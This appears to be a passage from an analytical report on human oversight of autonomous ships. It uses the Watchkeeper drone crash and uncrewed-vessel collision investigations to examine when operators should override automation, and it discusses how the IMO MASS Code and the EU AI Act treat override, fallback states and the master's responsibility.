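On 13 June 2018, the crew of a Watchkeeper, a military reconnaissance drone, cut its engine as it climbed away from a runway in Wales because they thought it had landed. In *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) used Neisser's perceptual cycle to reconstruct the crew's reasoning from the official accident report and discussions with four specialists.

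Two pilots at a ground control station were supervising an automatic landing in a crosswind. The aircraft touched down, but its landing system did not detect the touchdown. The system therefore aborted the landing and started to climb for another attempt, as designed. Meanwhile, the aircraft had drifted off the runway.

Air traffic control had told the crew that the aircraft had touched down. The video showed grass below that did not appear to be moving. The camera faced backwards, which was standard during landing to protect it from insects and debris. Another display showed an alert about the automatic abort, but it was inconspicuous and the pilots missed it.

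The crew thought the aircraft was on the grass. The drift had seemed normal at first because aircraft had drifted from the centreline on earlier landings at this airport. The crew knew from trials that the aircraft lost speed much faster on grass, and that they would have to cut the engine quickly.

The first pilot commanded an abort, but the aircraft did not respond because it had already aborted automatically. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine, and the aircraft fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. The crew had about six seconds between the automatic abort and the engine cut. Lynch and colleagues give the gap between the automatic and manual aborts as four seconds in one passage and two in another, but only four fits the six-second total.

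The analysts' alternative differs from the actual events once air traffic control reports the touchdown. The pilots check the landing display, expecting "ground contact" and then "free roll", but see the abort alert. The altitude and rate of climb confirm that the aircraft is flying, so they leave the engine running.

The pilot wrongly rejected the automation by cutting the engine, but distrust of the landing system does not explain this well. The pilot had first commanded the aircraft to do exactly what it was already doing. If the controls had shown "already aborted, climbing", the pilot might not have cut the engine. A ship's controls could likewise tell the operator when a command is unnecessary, so that the operator does not mistake the lack of a response for a fault.

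The station held five people that day instead of the usual three because the flight was part of a training exercise, and the extra people did not help. Someone behind the pilots said "engine cut", but the pilots could not tell who. The instructor had also asked the first pilot to take the lead, which left it unclear whether that pilot needed the instructor's agreement.

The pilots had never experienced this combination of events, and their simulator could not reproduce it. The simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft's system had 760 possible failures and alerts. Lynch and colleagues suggest more training scenarios, but no course could cover every combination. The crew also did not know how the landing system worked. Teaching them when it aborts and where to see that it has aborted might have prepared them for more failures than a few more scenarios.

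#### How far the case applies to ships

Lynch and colleagues accept that the comparison is limited because ships move more slowly than aircraft and in only two dimensions. Few ship operators will have to decide in six seconds, although a ship's slow response uses up some of the extra time. Cutting the engine is also usually less dangerous on a ferry than on an aircraft.

The crew's confusion about what the automation was doing applies more directly to autonomous ships. Some participants in Christensen and colleagues' harbour runs could not tell whether the automation was steering. If a ferry fails to detect that it has docked and backs away to try again, an operator whose camera shows only the quay might think the ferry is stationary and open the gate for passengers.

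The Swedish operator who praised the camera picture had used it to see what was on the water. The Watchkeeper crew used theirs to judge what the aircraft was doing, which a backward view of grass could not reliably show. Lynch and colleagues suggest either switching off the video during landing or training pilots in when to use it. Switching it off would be a poor solution for a ferry, because the operator may have no other way to see a swimmer. Showing the ferry's current action on the camera picture would be safer.

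### Investigations of uncrewed vessels

Few official investigations of uncrewed vessels show what the remote operator knew and did. The most useful one covers a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 between a recreational motorboat and a small uncrewed research vessel operated by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, issued its recommendations in October 2026.

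According to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), the research vessel was in a mode that returned it to preset waypoints if it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from its position. A remote pilot was monitoring it passively. He was at home and the vessel's navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The motorboat approached at about 20 knots without using AIS or radar, which was legal for a boat of its size. Its driver had little chance of seeing a vessel that rose only a foot above the water in three-foot waves. The collision threw the driver to the deck, causing minor injuries, and wrecked the research vessel.

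The pilot had little chance of detecting the motorboat either, because the cameras were off and it was sending no AIS signal. At 20 knots the boat covered about 620 metres a minute, so he would have had to detect it from that distance to have even one minute's warning. Neither outlet reports whether he knew it was coming. If he did not, he never decided whether his vessel should stay in its path.

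The operator had made the relevant decision earlier, when he left the vessel to hold its position in an area popular with recreational boats. The NTSB judged his monitoring insufficient and recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to the vessel's actual autonomy, the mode it is in and the area where it is operating. This seems sensible, because "holding position" can sound safe even though the function corrects drift without keeping a lookout.

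Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) is investigating a more recent collision. Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision* reports that on 19 September 2025 the uncrewed X-18 collided in the North Sea with the *Iceni Legend*, which carries workers to offshore wind farms. The MAIB does not appear to have published its findings, so the case cannot yet help explain operators' decisions.

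*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, describes a crewed vessel that was heading into the sun's reflection and reportedly did not see the USV. The USV sank immediately after the collision. The reflection helps explain why the crew did not turn, but not what the USV's remote operator knew.

SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel whose marine team had raised concerns about worsening weather. Commercial pressure extended the mission anyway, and the vessel capsized on its way back. The decision here was whether to continue a voyage, not whether to accept a manoeuvre chosen by software. CHIRP asks whether decision-makers accept more risk when nobody is on board. If operators think the same way, they may let a doubtful manoeuvre go ahead when only equipment is at stake,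 though probably less readily on a passenger ferry.

### Which decisions leave a record

Accident reports give a distorted picture of how well operators judge automation. The table shows the size of the distortion for the first operator in the earlier signal detection example. It sorts that operator's 1,000 decisions by outcome, under the same assumptions as before and with the added assumption that 10% of takeovers go wrong.

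| Operator's decision | Number | Accidents | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right acceptance** | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| **Right rejection** | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| **Wrong rejection** | 190 | 19 | 171 |
| **Wrong acceptance** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The operator made the wrong decision in 200 of 1,000 cases, or 20%. But an investigator who studied only the 33 accidents would find a wrong decision in 29 of them, or 88%. The 760 cases in which the operator rightly accepted the ship's decision would probably go unreported, including any in which the ship turned away from a real danger and the operator let it.

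Interviews about successful takeovers have the opposite bias, because they can make unnecessary takeovers seem necessary. This operator could describe 207 takeovers that ended without an accident and might sincerely remember many of them as narrow escapes, although only 36 were necessary. The dynamic-positioning incidents are probably more reliable in this respect, because a ship's departure from its position is some independent evidence of a problem.

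Larger collections of accidents do not remove this bias. *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents* (Kaci and Sharma, 2026) coded 569 decision points from British reports on 30 groundings since 2012. Two patterns of factors that tended to occur together accounted for about 63% of the variation. In "passive navigation", someone alone on watch relied too much on automation, did not use available information and failed to make critical decisions. In "overloaded navigation", busy crews communicated badly and corrected the ship's course too late.

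Both patterns are plausible and fit the experiments on complacency and workload. But every ship in the sample ran aground, and lone watchkeepers who relied on automation may have been just as common on ships that arrived safely. The 569 decision points also amount to fewer than 569 independent cases, because each accident supplied 19 on average. Kaci and Sharma conclude that a few mechanisms govern groundings, but their data show only which factors occur together when a ship is already heading aground.

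#### Memory and hindsight

The main finding about dynamic positioning depends on operators' memories of what they knew before an incident became critical. By the time they were interviewed, they knew how the incident had ended and usually what had caused it. An operator who later learned that a sensor had failed might mistakenly remember feeling uneasy beforehand. This would inflate the number of incidents in which operators seemed to have realised there was a problem.

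Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may also have affected their analysis, because they knew that the abort alert was the most important item on the pilots' screens. The pilots had six seconds to consider several sources of information, two of which seemed to show that the aircraft was on the ground. If it really had landed on the grass, cutting the engine quickly might have looked like good judgement.

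One way to reduce this bias would be to show experienced pilots the same displays and video from several landings, stop each recording just before the engine cut, and ask them what to do. The recordings should include some aircraft that had actually landed. If most pilots also cut the engine of the aircraft that was climbing, the display would be a better explanation than the crew's carelessness.

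Researchers who study these incidents sometimes lack technical details. The Ministry of Defence (2019) redacted parts of the Watchkeeper accident report before releasing it, in some cases to protect a contractor's information about its system. Outsiders may therefore know more about the pilots' mistakes than about why the automation behaved as it did.

Remote operations centres could produce better evidence by recording ordinary decisions as well as accidents. They could save the displays, commands and camera images from a random sample of manoeuvres, including those the operator did not override, and ask experts who don't know the outcomes to judge each decision. The Lake Erie vessel could not have contributed to such a sample because its cameras and video recording were switched off.

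## What the rules on human oversight ask of the operator

Under the MASS Code, whose text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), an autonomous ship should log enough data to restore a complete record of its operations, including automated decisions, and store it for at least 30 days. Investigators can use this log to see whether an operator overrode the ship. To judge whether the operator should have done so, they also need to know what operators are expected to do under the rules.

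### Which ships the Code covers, and when

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, and to the remote operations centres that control them. The ships are mostly larger ones on international voyages. It applies only where the government of the country where the ship is registered considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. Ships with a crew are not exempt, and NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* said the same of a late draft.

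Few of the real vessels in the research fall under the Code. *Estelle* carries passengers, NOAA's vessel on Lake Erie was government-owned, and Christensen and colleagues' research vessel is five metres long. But IMO invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) sets out the path to binding rules:

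- **December 2026:** the committee starts work on a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the voluntary Code.
- **2028:** IMO develops the mandatory version.
- **By 1 July 2030:** IMO expects to adopt it.
- **1 January 2032:** it enters into force.

gCaptain calls this a compressed timetable for an industry used to waiting decades for new rules. It is certainly short for learning about rare emergencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 autonomous ships sail for three years and that a ship has a serious fire once in 500 years of service. The whole fleet would then expect 0.6 fires.

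Ramidi's opinion article *The MASS Code* (2026) urges owners to use the period to record near misses, interventions, lost connections and false alarms. Those records would be useful, but experts would still have to judge which interventions were right.

### What each duty requires in practice

Under the Code, crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should be able to understand its outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. The first column of the table lists these and related duties, and the other columns suggest what a person would need to carry them out.

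| Duty in the Code | See | Know | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verify the ship's decisions** | The planned path and an independent view of the water | Which hazards the software tends to miss | Compare the two while there is time to change course |
| **Respond to a fallback state** | An alert that gives the cause | What the ship will do next, and whether it suits the hazard | Let it continue or take control |
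| **Override the navigation system** | Whether software or a person is steering | Whether taking over is riskier than the ship's own action | Take control and steer safely |
| **Approve a new voyage plan** (master) | The old and new routes | Whether the ship can still follow the new one | Check the plan, then approve or refuse it |
| **Answer for the ship** (master) | Its alerts, at all times | The condition of the ship and the control room | Intervene when necessary |

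The Code also states that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, but it does not specify a minimum time. A designer could call 20 seconds ample, although the captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they would need almost three minutes in an emergency.

#### Notice and fallback

A ship's "operational envelope" describes what the whole ship can do and within what limits. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance. It does not need human approval to do so, but it should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters the state and while it remains there. It should also raise an alert if it cannot enter a fallback state or if a critical system is about to exceed its design conditions.

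All these alerts depend on the ship detecting that it is in trouble, and it will not detect this if it misidentifies a swimmer as a buoy. An ordinary avoiding turn does not count as a fallback state either. The ship should alert the master if circumstances require it to depart from the voyage plan, but it may deviate from the planned route within preset limits. It could therefore make a short turn towards the swimmer without any alert.

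Under the Code, the fallback response must be predefined and testable. "Stop and hold position" clearly meets that requirement. The fallback manoeuvre in Christensen and colleagues' system may not, because a vision-language model chooses the path on the spot. A regulator might accept a predefined procedure for choosing paths or insist on a fixed action. A fixed action is easier to test but may suit the hazard badly. The raters of the harbour pictures, for example, seldom accepted holding position near divers.

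The Code is more specific about a fire on the ship itself. The ship should have independent means of detecting and confirming a fire, which gives an operator a second source to check. This doesn't help with smoke from a neighbouring boat. The ship and its control room should also have a plan that enables the master to assist people in distress, but the Code does not settle whether a ship should stop beside a swimmer or keep its thrusters well away.

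#### Override

A 2024 draft would have required navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted provision omits "at all times". It requires that people can override the system from any location where they can control navigation. The means of override must be simple, independent of the system and give them control immediately.

The new wording is more realistic for a ship whose only operator is ashore, because nobody ashore can override the ship while the connection is down. The Code deals with that case separately, by having the ship monitor its connection and enter a fallback state when necessary. But something close to "at all times" remains elsewhere, in the provision that operators responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome. No operator can guarantee that while the connection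 is down, and Bainbridge would doubt that anyone could after hours of quiet monitoring.

Porathe asks whether automation should be able to overrule an operator who is about to run the ship aground. The provision on immediate control appears to largely rule this out, at least while the operator is at a working control station.

The Code partly addresses the confusion in the harbour runs about who was steering. The control room and the ship should both clearly show where control lies, and two locations should never have control at once. But an operator could not tell from a label reading "control: shore" whether the software ashore was steering or waiting for a command, so designers would have to show that as well.

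### The master's approval and responsibility

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever its mode of operation. The master may be ashore. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

The navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan without the master's approval, which includes checking that the plan is correct. Together with the provisions on fallback and override, this gives a cargo ship much the same arrangements as Christensen and colleagues' vessel. The ship can avoid a collision by itself but must wait for approval before diverting to another port. If the connection fails, a master ashore cannot approve a diversion, so the ship is limited to its existing plan and fallback states.

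Whether a manoeuvre counts as avoidance or a change of plan depends on the preset limits for leaving the route. Wide limits let the ship make large detours that no person has approved, but with narrow limits it may need permission in the middle of an emergency.

If there are crew or other people on board, the master should be on board too. If that rule were extended to passenger ships, it would forbid the arrangement in the second *Estelle* exercise, where passengers faced a fire while their master was ashore. The Code covers one case of people on board without a master, which is when an uncrewed ship picks up survivors. They should have a way to communicate with the remote operations centre.

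The Code does not limit a master to one ship, although each ship can have only one master at a time. Under the Code, adding a second ship to a control room approved for one may require a review of that approval. Ramidi argues that owners should staff control rooms for the worst credible demand rather than the average. A master with six ships might be formally responsible for all of them but understand the emergency on only one.

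### A working override does not ensure good judgement

An inspector can test an override in an afternoon by having someone press the button, timing the response, and repeating the test with a component disconnected. Testing whether operators know when to press the button requires an experiment like the one in Storfjorden, where the officers had a working override and still made the wrong decision in at least a quarter of the runs.

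The approval process covers some of what affects operators' judgement. Companies should describe how they divide tasks between people and software so that regulators can evaluate the operators' workload and support. Remote operators should also take part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios". But the Code does not require companies to measure wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, so a ship could pass after a trial in which every manoeuvre was safe.

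Remote operators should meet at least the qualifications that the STCW Convention, the international treaty on seafarers' training, requires for their role. They should also have training in remote operation and the ship's systems, get to know each ship assigned to them, and take part in relevant emergency drills. Where a ship has a crew, the crew and the operators ashore should train together for emergencies and system failures. The gamers in Veitch and colleagues' experiment would therefore have to qualify before they could supervise a real ship under the Code.

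These requirements should help operators understand the automation, which the Watchkeeper crew did not. They do not specify that operators practise rejecting decisions that are plausible but unsafe. Ramidi recommends simulator training with degraded sensors, conflicting information and broken connections. Ramidi also recommends assessing operators on the quality of their decisions, when they intervene and how well they recover. That would come closer to testing judgement, provided some exercises reward operators for not intervening.

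The rules let governments count remote work as equivalent to sea service when operators renew their certificates. An operator could then stay certified for years without handling a ship at sea. By Bainbridge's argument, the operator's ship-handling skill would fade over that time.

### Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes human oversight in more detail than the MASS Code does. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Code's provisions on human oversight do not mention.

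Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally does not apply directly to ship navigation systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act lists the Marine Equipment Directive in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI connected with products regulated by the laws in that section, and Article 14 is not one of them.

The Act can still have an indirect effect. Article 105 amends the Marine Equipment Directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for AI safety components. Those requirements would then apply to shipowners through rules on marine equipment.

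Article 14 also does not apply to a navigation system outside the directive, unless the system counts as high-risk for another reason. Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, includes safety components for managing road traffic but does not mention navigating ships. Recreational craft are the main exception, because the law on them is listed in Section A of Annex I. Article 14 can apply to an AI safety component on a yacht if the product needs an independent conformity assessment.

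Even where Article 14 applies, an operator could still have the power to intervene without the judgement to do so correctly. The article requires designers to make oversight possible, but sets no standard for how often the person overseeing the system must be right.

### Whether the ship should wait for a person

"Meaningful human control" is a common term for oversight that involves more than giving people a button to press. Aarset (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that *Safety by Design*, a book on automation and remote operation, uses the term to mean that people stay aware of the situation, keep the authority to decide and remain able to intervene.

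Van de Merwe and Veitch, who wrote a 2026 chapter on oversight in ship autonomy, have each led simulator research relevant to this definition. Their findings on displays and takeover times suggest that an operator with full authority may still lack the information or time to use that authority well.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a broader account in 2018, in which a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons that matter to people, and if somebody involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A ship could meet these conditions even if it turned away from a swimmer without an operator's approval. It would fail the first if it steered towards the swimmer because it had not recognised a person, even if an operator had a veto. So the two accounts can differ on whether a ship must wait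 for a person.

The best argument for a veto is that the operator may have information the software lacks. For instance, a harbour master may have just reported divers by radio. People may also reasonably want a human to make choices that have no clearly correct answer, such as whether to approach someone in the water.

The argument for letting the ship act first is that waiting can cause the accident. Ramidi argues that a safe fallback cannot depend on perfect communications or on a person understanding the situation immediately. This matters more when delay is more dangerous.

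Suppose that 5% of a ship's chosen actions are unsafe and would cause harm, and that an operator catches 80% of those, as in the earlier signal detection example. If the ship acts at once, the chance of harm is 5%. If it waits for the operator, and $w$ is the chance that the delay itself causes harm, the total is

$$w + (1-w)(0.2 \times 0.05)$$

Waiting is safer only if $w$ is below about 4%. The example favours waiting because it assumes that the operator never refuses a safe action and cannot correct the ship once it has started to act. A few minutes' delay may carry almost no risk when the ship is diverting to another port, but the risk of waiting could easily exceed 4% when the ship is half a minute from a burning boat. This difference supports the Code's decision to require approval for voyage plans but not for fallback states.

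The Code neither requires nor rules out giving the operator time to veto an avoiding manoeuvre before it begins. Where slowing down is safe, a designer could have the ship slow immediately and give the operator time to veto the turn that follows.

### Blame for decisions that operators could not assess

A human veto also gives investigators someone to blame. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

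In a hypothetical emergency, a ship's screen labels a swimmer as a buoy and the ship begins a turn that will hit the swimmer. The operator has 15 seconds, sees a sensible plan and lets it continue. The log shows that the override was working and that nobody used it. Judged only by the duty to be always prepared to take over, the operator failed. But the Code also states that the operator should have had sufficient information, and the label was wrong. Under a separate provision, the companies that develop, deploy or operate software should be accountable for how it performs. An investigator who applies all three provisions has reason to examine the software and the length of the warning before the operator's conduct.

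Ramidi proposes that companies decide in advance who may override automated actions, change the voyage plan or allow the ship to operate with a known fault. This would prevent arguments after an accident about who had the authority. It could also make the crumple zone worse if a company gives the operator authority to override without checking that the operator has time to use it.

Ole Andreas Alsos, an editor of *Safety by Design*, argues in Aarset's review that safety has to be part of the relationship between people and technology from the start of development. The Code similarly calls for human-centred design throughout a system's life, but it specifically requires remote operators to take part only in validation. By then, changing the warning time may mean replacing sensors or rewriting the navigation software, so an owner under pressure to start service may prefer to add a paragraph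 to the operators' instructions.

It is fairer to hold a master responsible for decisions made before the emergency than for those made during it. The Code preserves the master's overriding authority, which has long let masters put safety before a company's instructions. A master who knows that the ship gives only 15 seconds' warning can refuse to let it sail autonomously through a crowded anchorage. If the master agrees to the passage anyway, an investigator can reasonably criticise that decision, even if nobody could have assessed the final turn in time.
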